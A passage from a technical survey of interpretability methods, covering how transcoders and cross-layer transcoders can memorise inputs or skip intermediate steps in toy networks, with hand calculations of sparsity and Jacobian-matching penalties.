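For each coordinate, one neuron passes on positive values, and the other passes on negative values with the sign flipped. On the input (0.5, −0.8, 0), the positive neuron for the first coordinate gives 0.5, the negative neuron for the second gives 0.8, and the other four stay at zero. The output is (0.5, 0.8, 0).

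The task comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers first trained small networks to reproduce their input, but those networks used the nonlinearity only where they had to. No linear layer can compute absolute value, so a network trained on that task has to use the nonlinearity. A network with six neurons, trained on three coordinates, learned the solution above up to a rescaling of its weights, so the formula describes what training finds as well as what a person would write down. Olah uses the formula itself as the network instead of training one, so the algorithm is known for certain.

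His inputs are sparse. Each coordinate takes a random value between −1 and 1 with a probability he calls the density, and otherwise it is zero. With 20 coordinates and a density of 0.1, for example, two coordinates are non-zero on average, so a transcoder that copied the network would have two active features on a typical input.

For the sparsity penalty he uses a tanh function, as CLTs do. The L1 penalty, which is the plain sum of activations, gave messier transcoders that used their spare capacity for duplicate features. A hand calculation suggests that this happens because L1 is the same for one feature with activation 1 as for two copies with activation 0.5 each. In contrast, $\tanh(2a)$, where $a$ is the activation, gives a penalty of 0.96 for the single feature and 1.52 for the two copies. Before CLTs, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that a tanh penalty made sparse autoencoders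 more accurate at a given sparsity but much harder to interpret, because too many of their features were active too often.

When trained on these inputs, the transcoder learned the network's own features almost exactly, one for each side of each coordinate. So it has enough capacity to represent these features, and training can find them.

### Repeating one input

Olah then changed only the data. For a fixed share of the training inputs he used the same point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The network has no special treatment for $p$. Three of its positive neurons activate, and the output is again $p$. But when $p$ made up 5% of the inputs, the transcoder learned a feature that contributes

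$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. The dot product $p \cdot x$ adds up the first three coordinates, $\lambda$ scales the sum, and $b$ sets a threshold. Above the threshold, the feature writes a multiple of $p$. Olah's name for it is a datapoint feature.

For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the sum at $p$ is 3, the activation is 1, and the feature writes exactly $p$. A random input activates the feature only if its first three coordinates add up to more than 2, so all three have to be non-zero and mostly large. The probability of this is the cube of the density divided by 48, or about one in 48,000 at a density of 0.1.

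The transcoder learns this feature because of the sparsity penalty. At $p$, one active feature replaces three, which at 5% repetition reduces the average number of active features per input by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The feature does not reduce reconstruction error, since the true features are already exact at $p$.

To collect the full saving, the transcoder also has to silence the three ordinary features at $p$, or the output there would be too large. Olah found that it had done so by rotating their encoders. A further hand calculation shows that this has a price. For a feature to be exact when only $x_1$ is non-zero, it needs a weight of 1 on $x_1$ and no threshold. To be silent at $p$ as well, its weights on $x_2$ and $x_3$ must add up to −1 or less. With weights of −0.6 each, it computes

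$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6\,x_2 - 0.6\,x_3)$$

which is zero at $p$. But if $x_2$ is −0.5 and everything else is zero, the feature activates at 0.3 and writes a false 0.3 to the first output. A threshold would reduce such errors at the cost of others. They become rarer as the non-zero coordinates do, so memorising should pay best when the other inputs are very sparse. That is a prediction from the arithmetic, and Olah does not report testing it.

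The datapoint feature cannot be detected from the output at $p$, but it responds wrongly to a small change in the input. If the third coordinate drops to 0.9, the network returns (1, 1, 0.9). In the transcoder, the sum is 2.9, the activation is 0.9, and the output is (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), with the rotated features still inactive. Changing the third input has changed the transcoder's first two outputs, which do not depend on that input in the network.

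Olah thinks language models very likely memorise some of their data, and a faithful transcoder should then have datapoint features. Being able to read such a feature would not show whether the model or only the transcoder had memorised the input.

The repetition in this test is artificial. A single vector makes up a twentieth of the training data, whereas in a language model the same word usually reaches an MLP as a slightly different vector each time, because attention has mixed in information from earlier words. Stock phrases might produce nearly identical vectors, but it is unknown how similar they would have to be to cause false memorisation, since Olah repeated his point exactly.

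### Measuring memorisation

To compare many training runs, Olah needed a score for memorisation. For each feature $f$, he takes the vector $y_f(p)$ that it writes at $p$ and computes

$$m(f, p) = \text{ReLU}\left(y_f(p) \cdot \hat{p} - \max_{j \le 3}\, y_f(p) \cdot e_j\right)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the vector of length 1 in the direction of $p$, and $e_j$ is the axis of coordinate $j$. The score is positive when a feature explains more of $p$ as a whole than of any single coordinate. The true feature for $x_1$ writes (1, 0, 0), which gives 0.58 − 1, so its score is zero. The datapoint feature writes (1, 1, 1) and scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. Adding up the scores of all features gives the memorisation of the transcoder.

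Olah considers the measure crude. A feature that writes (1, 1, 0) scores 0.15 although it does not store $p$, and the measure ignores what a feature does on all other inputs.

He compares the learned features with a library of ideal circuits, which contains the positive and negative feature of each coordinate and the datapoint feature. He runs the same large sample of inputs through each ideal circuit and each learned feature, and joins each one's contributions to the output into one long vector. He then uses compressed sensing, a technique for explaining a signal as a combination of a few known components, to express each learned vector in terms of the library. The part that the library doesn't explain is left as a residual. Because the method compares contributions and not weights, a learned feature still matches if its encoder is doubled and its decoder halved.

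This is how Olah could see both the datapoint feature and the rotated features around it. The method depends on having a library of suitable candidates, including the incorrect solution that the transcoder might learn. Listing these candidates is easy when the data has one repeated point, but nobody could do it for a language model.

### Repetition times sparsity

A transcoder memorises falsely only if its training data contains a repeated input and its training penalises active features. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product controls whether datapoint features form.

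The hand calculation makes this plausible. Suppose each active feature adds a penalty $s$ to the loss and $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the inputs. Memorising $p$ then lowers the average loss by up to $2rs$. If $p$ becomes five times rarer, a penalty five times as strong keeps the gain the same. The rotated features' reconstruction errors on other inputs hardly depend on $r$ or $s$, so memorisation should begin once $rs$ exceeds some threshold.

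The product matters in practice because researchers raise the sparsity penalty to get circuits they can read. If the result holds more widely, each increase makes rarer inputs worth memorising.

### Matching the Jacobian

The datapoint feature has the right output at $p$ but the wrong response to small changes. The layer's Jacobian, with a row for each output and a column for each input, records exactly those responses. On the first three coordinates at $p$, with all other transcoder features silent, the two Jacobians are

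$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

They differ by 1 in six places, so the sum of the squared differences, called the squared Frobenius norm, is 6. A more selective datapoint feature, with $\lambda = 2$ and $b = 5$, still writes $p$ exactly and activates on fewer other inputs, but it does worse, with a squared difference of 27.

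Olah has a more general reason for looking at Jacobians. For a layer of ReLU neurons,

$$J(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} w_{\text{out},i}\, w_{\text{in},i}^{T}$$

where $w_{\text{in},i}$ and $w_{\text{out},i}$ are the input and output weights of neuron $i$. Reordering the neurons leaves this sum unchanged, and so does doubling a neuron's input weights while halving its output weights. The Jacobian thus discards differences between two sets of weights that have no bearing on the computation. Taken over many inputs, it also shows which neurons are active together.

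He therefore adds a penalty to the transcoder's loss, which he calls Jacobian matching:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

Computing this exactly would be extremely expensive for a large layer. The cheaper way is to multiply both matrices by a random vector $v$ and compare the results, since

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = K\, \mathbb{E}_v \|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|_2^2$$

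where $\mathbb{E}_v$ is the average over random vectors. Olah does not explain the constant $K$. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, derive the same kind of identity in order to make image classifiers less sensitive to noise. For random vectors of length 1, the constant is the number of dimensions of the vector. With entries drawn from a standard normal distribution, as in an algorithm from *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), it is 1.

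We can check the identity on the example above by letting each entry of $v$ be 1 or −1 at random, for which $K$ is also 1. Of the eight such vectors in three dimensions, the two whose entries all have the same sign give a squared difference of 12 and the other six give 4, so the average is 6. A single vector gives a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over a batch. In batches of 100 images, Hoffman and colleagues got nearly the same results with one random vector per image as with the exact calculation, and training took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty. Their networks were small classifiers, so that figure may not hold for transcoders.

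When Olah added the penalty to his toy problem, the datapoint feature disappeared. The features for the first three coordinates stayed slightly rotated, so the transcoder was still not an exact copy of the network. The hand calculation suggests that the incentive to memorise vanishes once the weight on the Jacobian term exceeds a third of what each active feature adds to the loss. This is because memorising $p$ uses two fewer active features there but produces a squared Jacobian difference of 6. The frequency of $p$ makes no difference, because both effects occur on the same inputs.

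Jacobian matching also gives the transcoder information it would not otherwise get. It could help a PLT distinguish the two versions of the digit program proposed above, because the second MLP responds to changes in the remainder in one version and to changes in the digit in the other. But the penalty still acts only at or very near the training inputs.

### Satisfying the penalty without the right features

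A transcoder can match a derivative at one point without computing the function properly around it, so the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) overstates the effect of Jacobian matching when it describes the method as forcing the transcoder towards a more similar computational procedure. Olah compares this problem to gradient masking in research on adversarial attacks, where models learn to manipulate their own gradients. A transcoder can do this by creating features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to the L1 penalty, but they contribute fully to the Jacobian.

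The datapoint feature could hide in this way. Suppose the transcoder adds

$$-e_1 \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 - 1.99)$$

and the corresponding feature for each of the other two outputs. At $p$ each has an activation of only 0.01, so the output barely changes. But together they cancel all six wrong entries of the Jacobian. The table compares the possible solutions at $p$. In both penalty rows, the activation $a$ is scaled by the length of the decoder vector, as in a CLT.

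| At the repeated point | Three true features | Datapoint feature | Datapoint feature and three masking features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Jacobian difference | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| L1 penalty | 3.00 | 1.73 | 1.76 |
| Penalty $\tanh(100a)$ | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.28 |
| Active features | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The masked solution has only a slightly higher L1 penalty than the datapoint feature alone, and its Jacobian is perfect, but it is still wrong. At (1, 1, 0.9), two of the masking features switch off and the output is (0.9, 0.9, 0.89). Counting active features would rule this solution out, as would the steep tanh penalty in the table. With a gentler function, $\tanh(10a)$, the penalty would be only 1.30, which would not rule it out. This agrees with Olah's remark that tanh helps significantly, but also shows that how much it helps depends on how steep the function is.

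He suggests a further penalty on the size of each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the length of its encoder vector times the length of its decoder vector. A hand calculation gives 3 for the true features, 3 for the datapoint feature and 7.24 for the masked solution. The penalty would therefore discourage the masking but not the memorising, and would work only alongside Jacobian matching.

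### Why a perfect match may be wrong

The absolute-value network has two neurons for every coordinate, so it needs no superposition. Olah's intuition is that when a network does use superposition, a transcoder should not match its Jacobian perfectly. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. When that feature alone is active, all ten neurons are on. The Jacobian should then have one large singular value (how much a matrix stretches inputs along one of a set of perpendicular directions) for the active feature. It should also have nine small ones for the other things those neurons help to represent. A transcoder that reproduced the small ones would be modelling a side effect of shared neurons.

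"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) describes a network on which researchers could test a transcoder. The network has 40 neurons for 100 coordinates, where the exact solution needs 200 neurons, and with sufficiently sparse inputs it learned to compute absolute values in superposition. In a case with less superposition, which the researchers examined closely, one neuron served two coordinates with very unequal weights. The first coordinate strongly disturbed the output for the second, and another neuron suppressed the disturbance. It is less obvious here what the transcoder should find. The transcoder could find clean features for the two absolute values, which would describe the function that the network approximates, or the shared neuron and its suppressor, which would describe how the network approximates it.

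Sparsity also limits the rank of the transcoder's Jacobian, the number of independent directions it acts on. Each active feature adds one outer product to this matrix, so its rank cannot exceed the number of active features. At $p$, the network's Jacobian has rank 3 and a single feature supplies rank 1, so even the best single feature would leave a squared difference of 2. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out this rank limit as a weakness of transcoders and replaces each feature with a small linear map that switches on and off as a unit and can have a much higher rank.

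A poor match is therefore hard to interpret in real models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and its MLP in Gemma 3 4B, where 1 would be a perfect match. Wrong mechanisms would lower that number, but so would superposition and the limit on rank.

Olah's test also has only one layer, so the transcoder replaces the whole computation and has no intermediate result to skip. CLTs trained on a two-layer network have learned lookup features that do skip one. It is also unclear how to apply Jacobian matching to a CLT. The original MLP's output depends only on the residual stream at its own layer, while the CLT's reconstruction of that output also depends on features that read from earlier layers, so someone would first have to decide which derivatives should match.

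## The two-layer Boolean network and the skipped step

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Georg Lange and colleagues used the hand-built Boolean network to test whether a CLT skips an intermediate step. The work came out of a one-week research sprint, and they posted it on the forum LessWrong on 2 February 2026. The machine-learning conference ICML lists an abstract with the same title for 2026, but the forum post appears to be the only detailed account.

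### The network and its two steps

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each of the four inputs is 1 for true or −1 for false. XOR (exclusive or) is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. This happens for 4 of the 16 possible input combinations.

The first MLP has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1) \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$

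$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1) \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

The second MLP has one neuron, which gives the answer:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

The network has no attention heads. Each of the nine values has its own dimension of the residual stream, so nothing is in superposition.

Neuron $e$ outputs 1 when a is true and b is false, and $f$ outputs 1 when b is true and a is false. Their sum is 1 if a XOR b is true and 0 otherwise. Neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for c and d. The second MLP adds the four neurons' outputs to count the true XORs, then subtracts 1, so its output is 1 only if both XORs are true. The table shows the network's values for one input that gives a true output and one that gives a false output.

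| Value | Input (1, −1, −1, 1) | Input (1, −1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $e$ | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 |
| $f$ | ReLU(−3) = 0 | ReLU(−3) = 0 |
| $g$ | ReLU(−3) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 |
| $h$ | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(−1) = 0 |
| $i$ | ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 |

Each XOR needs two neurons because of what Ameisen and colleagues call the parallelogram constraint. A neuron or transcoder feature takes a weighted sum of its inputs and activates if the sum is high enough. A single one computing a XOR b would have to activate on (1, −1) and (−1, 1) but not on (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The weighted sums for the first two inputs add up to the same total as those for the other two, so if both of the first pair are above the threshold, at least one of the second pair is too. Ameisen and colleagues use the constraint to explain why CLTs trained on language models contain lookup features for addition. A single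 feature for "the sum is 5" would have to activate on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so it would also activate on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

The constraint also limits how a CLT can skip the second step. A first-layer feature that activates only on true inputs can activate on just one of the four. To write the answer directly from the first layer, the CLT therefore needs either four such features or a combination in which other features cancel the errors, whereas the network needs one neuron.

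### What the two transcoders learned

Lange and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of both MLPs for all 16 inputs and trained a CLT with 32 JumpReLU features per layer until it converged. They standardised the activations so that errors in the two layers carried equal weight. The first-layer features read only a, b, c and d, while the second-layer features can also read the four intermediate values. They also trained a PLT for comparison.

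Both transcoders reconstructed both MLP outputs perfectly. But with a strong enough sparsity penalty, none of the CLT's second-layer features activated on any input. Its first-layer features produced the second MLP's output through their second decoder. They computed the intermediate values and the answer in parallel from the inputs, so the CLT did not use the intermediate values to get the answer.

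The researchers examined a CLT whose penalty they had tuned to give an L0 of about 2 over both layers. Eight of its 32 first-layer features were still in use. Four of them correspond to the four true inputs, and each writes the matching intermediate values and a positive contribution to the answer. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false. They remove the corresponding intermediate values and contribute negatively to the answer, which cancels any positive contribution on a false input. One feature is active on each true input, and two or three on each false one.

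The PLT kept the second step. Its second-layer encoder had non-zero weights only for $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and its second layer was active only on the four true inputs, like neuron $i$.

This success is less secure than it looks, for the reason given above for the digit program. The second MLP could have got the same answers directly from a, b, c and d with four neurons such as

$$\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$$

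each of which gives 1 on one true input and 0 on the other 15 inputs. Training on that network would give the same PLT, whose second step would then be wrong.

### Distinguishing a skipped step from cross-layer superposition

A CLT that shows a single step is correct when the layers really are in cross-layer superposition. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic on dictionaries that span several layers, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) describe such layers as almost parallel branches, each doing part of a one-step computation. They also warn that tracing circuits with features that span layers probably gives a causal description that differs from the model's actual mechanism.

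The Boolean CLT would be right if the network's two MLPs worked in parallel. To show that they work in sequence, Lange and colleagues cut the connection between them. The first MLP's output still counts towards the final result, but the second MLP no longer receives it. On the input (1, −1, −1, 1), the second MLP now receives zeros in place of $e$ and $h$, so it computes ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 and the network's answer changes from true to false. The cut does not change the CLT's answer, because that answer does not depend on $e$ or $h$.

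Removing the second neuron isn't enough to distinguish the real network from one that only counts the true XORs and writes the count into one dimension, with $e$ and $f$ in the first MLP and $g$ and $h$ in the second. Removing the second MLP would make that network's count wrong, just as removing the second neuron makes the real network's answer wrong. But cutting the connection between the MLPs wouldn't affect the count, because $g$ and $h$ read only $c$ and $d$. A CLT with all four features in its first layer would be a fair description of the counting network.

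Lange and colleagues also propose a simpler check, comparing the directions in which the earlier and later layers write. They consider nearly perpendicular directions unambiguous evidence of a multi-step circuit. That holds in their network, where every value has its own dimension, but the check is less reliable in trained models. Lindsey and colleagues found in an 18-layer model that a feature's direction drifts substantially from one layer to the next, even where the feature stays strong, and that some features change direction quickly. The direction can therefore change while the same feature continues through the model, so the cut is the better test.

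The cut is also harder to perform in a language model. The four dimensions between the Boolean network's MLPs hold only the intermediate values, but a language model layer's output contains many overlapping features, so withholding all of it from the next layer would disrupt much more than the step being tested. To withhold one intermediate feature, a researcher must already know its direction. If that direction comes from a PLT, the test depends on the PLT having found a real feature.

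### Why a sparsity penalty can favour skipping

Lange and colleagues attribute the skipped step to the training objective. A CLT has to activate some first-layer features anyway, to reproduce the output of the first MLP. Letting one of these features also write to a later layer adds very little to the penalty, whereas activating a new feature in that layer adds the full penalty for an active feature. If the early features have enough information to predict the later output, the penalty is lower when they produce it than when new features do.

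They consider two objections. The first is that a shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same function, so skipping a step should incur a large penalty. But the penalty applies only to features that are active on a given input, so a large lookup table with one active entry per input adds little to it, as long as the dictionary has room for the table. The dictionary here had 32 features per layer for 16 inputs.

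The other objection is that extra decoder vectors also increase the penalty. They do, but by less than separate features would, because the CLT penalty uses the joint length of a feature's decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers has a joint length of $\sqrt{N}$, while $N$ separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total of $N$. For nine layers, that is 3 instead of 9.

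The Boolean network is small enough to check this argument by hand. The calculation below, which is not from Lange and colleagues, compares three solutions that reconstruct both MLPs exactly on all 16 inputs. It assumes that the transcoders have no biases and that the outputs are not standardised.

- The true circuit has one feature for each of the five neurons. Each is active on a quarter of the inputs, which gives an average of 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 active features.
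- The skipping table has one feature for each of the 12 inputs on which at least one XOR is true. On the remaining four inputs, all MLP outputs are zero and no feature is needed. The feature for a given input writes the intermediate values that belong to it and, if both XORs are true, the answer as well. The average is 12/16 = 0.75.
- The two-layer table has the same 12 features, but they write only the intermediate values. A second-layer feature reads these and writes the answer on the four true inputs, which brings the average to 1.0. A PLT can learn this solution but not the skipping table.

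A lookup feature can use a JumpReLU threshold instead of a bias. To detect the input (1, −1, −1, 1), the encoder computes $(a - b - c + d)/4$. This is 1 on that input and at most 0.5 on any other, so with any threshold between 0.5 and 1, the feature is active only on that input.

The simplest penalty that includes decoder size multiplies each activation by the length of the decoder and adds up the results. Every feature in the true circuit writes a single 1, so the average cost is again 1.25. In the skipping table, eight features write one intermediate value and have length 1. The other four write two intermediate values and the answer, so their joint length is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. The average cost is

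$$\frac{8 \times 1 + 4 \times 1.73}{16} \approx 0.93$$

If the penalty uses the sum of the two layers' separate lengths, that sum is $\sqrt{2} + 1 \approx 2.41$ for each of those four features, and the penalty rises to 1.10. The last two columns of the table use the tanh penalty from Anthropic's CLTs, with the constant inside the tanh set to 1.

| Solution | Active features | Linear, joint length | Linear, summed lengths | Tanh, joint length | Tanh, summed lengths |
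|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True circuit | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Skipping table | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Two-layer table | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The skipping table has the lowest penalty in every column, though it ties with other solutions when the penalty is linear and adds the lengths separately. No exact solution can have fewer active features, because the first MLP's output is non-zero on 12 inputs and, without biases, each of those inputs needs at least one active feature. No exact solution can have a lower linear penalty either, because vectors that add up to a given output can't have a smaller total length than the output.

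The true circuit scores worst of the three on the objective throughout. It scores worse than the two-layer table because it activates two first-layer features on the true inputs, where the table activates one. The same advantage of activating fewer features leads to datapoint features in the absolute-value network, and it is available to PLTs too. The calculation supports the claim that the objective favours skipping, but it also suggests that skipping is only part of the problem, because even in a PLT, which can't skip, the objective favours replacing the four XOR neurons with a lookup table.

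The two errors are connected. Suppose a CLT has learned the four true first-layer features and still needs to produce the answer. It could use one second-layer feature, active on four inputs, or four first-layer lookup features, each active on one input and writing only the answer. Both options add 0.25 to the average number of active features, and every penalty in the table is the same for both. Skipping the step lowers the penalty only when one feature can write both the intermediate values and the answer, which in this network means the first layer has already become a lookup table.

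Standardising the outputs needn't change the ranking. All five neurons output 1 on a quarter of the inputs and 0 on the rest, so standardising scales them all by about 2.3 and shifts them all equally. If the transcoder has output biases to absorb the shift, the linear penalties all grow by the same factor.

### What the number of active features leaves open

The CLT that Lange and colleagues examined differed from the skipping table in the calculation. Its L0 was about 2, compared with 1.25 for the true circuit and a minimum of 0.75. The shortcut it learned was therefore less sparse than the true circuit by this measure, so L0 alone can't show that the objective favored the shortcut.

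Several things could explain the high number. The researchers tuned the penalty to reach an L0 of 2, and a stronger penalty might have given a sparser table. Standardising may also have raised the count, since it turns an output of 0 into about −0.58. Without output biases, a transcoder would then need active features even on the four inputs where the MLPs originally output 0, so the true circuit would also have an L0 above 1.25. Or training may have got stuck, since gradient descent works by small changes and can end at a solution that none of them improves, even when a much better one exists. In that case the skipped step would reflect a failure of training and be little evidence about the objective.

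Comparing losses would settle this. The five neurons translate directly into five CLT features, so the researchers could write the true circuit into a second CLT by hand, with the same 32 features per layer and the same standardised data. They would then calculate the full training loss of both CLTs, with the same sparsity penalty and constants as in training. A higher loss for the true circuit would mean that the shortcut is the better solution under the training objective, while a lower loss would mean that training missed a better solution.

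It would also be useful to continue training from the hand-written CLT. If the CLT drifts towards the lookup features, the true circuit is unstable under this objective. If it doesn't, the outcome depends partly on the starting weights, and repeated runs from random starting weights would show how often training reaches each solution. With 16 inputs and a few dozen features, these experiments would take little computing time.

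### Changes to the CLT and its penalty

Lange and colleagues suggest several remedies, none of which they had tried. They consider it most promising to add up the decoder lengths layer by layer instead of taking one joint length. A feature that writes equally to $N$ layers would then incur the same penalty as $N$ separate features.

In the hand calculation with a linear penalty, this removes the advantage of skipping the second step. The skipping table and the two-layer table both have a penalty of 1.10, so the CLT neither gains nor loses by leaving the step out. The true circuit still has a higher penalty, 1.25, so the remedy leaves the memorisation in the first layer.

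The change hardly helps with the tanh penalty. The skipping table's penalty rises only from 0.62 to 0.63, still well below the two-layer table's 0.79. The tanh function is already close to its upper limit for an active feature, so a longer decoder adds almost nothing, however one measures its length. A smaller constant inside the tanh would make the penalty more nearly linear and the change more effective, but the penalty would then approximate the number of active features less well.

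The only reported trial is consistent with this. Jakob Hansen, who has published CLTs for the Qwen 3 language models, commented on the forum post that he had experimented a little with summed lengths while training them. He saw little difference in how unevenly active features were spread over the layers, but the decoder lengths varied more widely, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh. He suggested that a separate penalty on decoder length might help. Hansen gave no figures, and he measured only where the active features were. He did not test whether the CLTs had skipped any particular step.

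The distribution of active features across layers is an ambiguous sign of skipped steps. Lange and colleagues recommend it as a warning signal, since a CLT that collapses later steps into early features should have many active features in early layers and few in late ones. The signal is very clear in their network, where one layer has no active features even though its neuron takes part in the computation. In a large model, however, the distribution may also reflect how hard each layer is to reconstruct. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base with a method that keeps exactly 360 active features per token, with their division among the layers learned in training. The middle layers received the most, up to 14.4 in layer 16, and the last layer received only 0.9. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of active features in a layer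 had a correlation of 0.85 with that layer's reconstruction error in a CLT with ten active features in every layer.

The earliest layers did not fit that pattern. Layer 3, for instance, received 13.8 features although it was easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the effect Lange and colleagues described, in which early features can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. They think this also explains why the last layers needed so few features of their own. This is evidence that early features help reconstruct later layers, which is legitimate if the layers really compute something jointly. The feature counts can't distinguish joint computation from skipped steps.

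The method used by Zhuo and colleagues has no sparsity penalty to change. For each token, it ranks all features by their activation multiplied by their joint decoder length and keeps the highest, so a longer decoder moves a feature up the ranking. Using summed lengths instead would further favour features that write to many layers, which is the opposite of what Lange and colleagues intend.

There is better evidence that summed lengths matter when the penalty is linear. Lindsey and colleagues used them for their crosscoders, which read and write at several layers, but noted that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features. Another note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, on crosscoders trained on two models at once, explains that summed lengths encourage features that belong to only one of the models, while a joint length does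 not. Lange and colleagues want this kind of separation between layers instead of models. Neither note tests whether the resulting circuits are faithful.

A second proposal is to limit how far a feature can write, for example to the next five layers. This would also reduce the number of decoders in a CLT for an 80-layer model from 3,240 to about 400. Lindsey and colleagues tried similar windows on their crosscoders, mainly to save computing time. Performance changed roughly evenly as the window grew from one layer to the whole model, and no width stood out as a good compromise. For the Boolean network, a window can't help unless it reduces the CLT to a PLT, because the skipped step is in the next layer. Lange and colleagues accept that the incentive would remain within each window, but expect the limit to prevent mainly the longer jumps.

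They also consider penalising differences in L0 between layers, but warn that this could force a CLT to create spurious features where a layer does very little. The Boolean network gives another reason for caution. Its true circuit averages 1.0 active features in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, while the skipping table averages 0.75 and 0. The difference is 0.75 in both cases, so the penalty would be the same. The two-layer table, at 0.75 and 0.25, has the smallest difference and would be penalised least.

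The last proposal is to reward features whose activations follow those of the original neurons. It should work well in this network because each neuron computes one meaningful value. In a language model, where a single neuron responds to many unrelated things, the same reward would make features more like the neurons that transcoders were meant to replace.

### Whether the steps matter if the answers are right

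Some readers of the forum post doubted that the result was a real fault. The CLT gives the right output for every possible input, and one commenter asked why the skipped step should matter if a single layer can do the whole task. Lange replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and that a one-layer solution can't be faithful to the original because it used two separate steps.

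Another commenter thought faithfulness matters only to the extent that an unfaithful circuit misleads people about how the model will behave on new inputs, so he wanted to see wrong predictions. He suggested trying the Boolean network on inputs other than 1 and −1 and comparing the CLT with the PLT there. Lange liked the test but didn't accept it as a definition of faithfulness. He gave the example of two programs that multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods, which makes the same point as Olah's sorting algorithms.

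The suggested test is easy to do by hand for the skipping table. For the input (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0), the network's $e$ is ReLU(1.5 + 1.5 − 1) = 2, the other three first-layer neurons are 0, and the output is ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. The table's output is wrong for any choice of threshold. The four features for inputs that begin with 1, −1 come closest to activating, each with a weighted sum of 0.75. If the threshold is 0.9, none of them activates and the output is 0. If the threshold is below 0.75, all four activate and two of them write to the answer, so the output is 1.5.

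This confirms that the table and the network are different functions when inputs aren't limited to Boolean values. It doesn't isolate the effect of the skipped step, because the two-layer table fails on the same input. With a threshold of 0.9, its first layer is also inactive, so its second-layer feature receives no input and the output is again 0. The error comes from the lookup features in the first layer, which both tables share. A PLT would therefore do better than a CLT on such inputs only if its first layer had learned something closer to what the real neurons compute.

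It is also debatable how much such an input can reveal about a Boolean network. At (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0), c and d are equal, so c XOR d should be false, and so should the whole expression. The network outputs 1 because $e$ is unusually large and has the same effect as two true XORs. The table's 0 is closer to the function the network was built to compute, but it wrongly predicts the network's output.

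The sceptical commenter has a better case with interventions, which expose the skipped step without any new values of a, b, c or d. If a researcher sets $e$ to 0 after the first MLP has run on the input (1, −1, −1, 1), the second MLP receives a total of 1 instead of 2, and the network's answer changes from true to false. The two-layer table's answer also changes, because its second-layer feature reads the intermediate values. The skipping table would still give "true". Anyone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the intermediate values have no effect on the answer, and would mispredict what happens when something else in the model changes them.

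## Feature recovery in larger networks with known weights

The Boolean network has only five neurons. Several studies from 2026 use larger test networks, with up to thousands of known features, though the algorithm that connects those features may be unknown. These tests show whether a method finds the right features, which is necessary for finding the right circuit.

### A language model built like a transcoder

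In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina describe a small language model whose MLPs already have the form that a transcoder tries to uncover. Each MLP computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}} \cdot \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x))$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each neuron $i$ has a key and a value. The key $k_i$ is a row of $V_{\text{in}}$ and determines which inputs activate the neuron. The value $v_i$ is a column of $V_{\text{out}}$, which the layer scales by the activation $a_i$ and adds to the residual stream. If $S$ is the set of active neurons, the output is

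$$y = \sum_{i \in S} a_i\, v_i$$

The model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The researchers trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. They made 35 versions, combining seven MLP widths with four values of $K$ and a dense variant without TopK, and trained each on about 4.9 billion tokens. When only a few neurons can be active, some are never selected and so never learn. To prevent this, every 1,000 steps the researchers gave new random weights to any neuron that was active on fewer than 5 tokens in a million.

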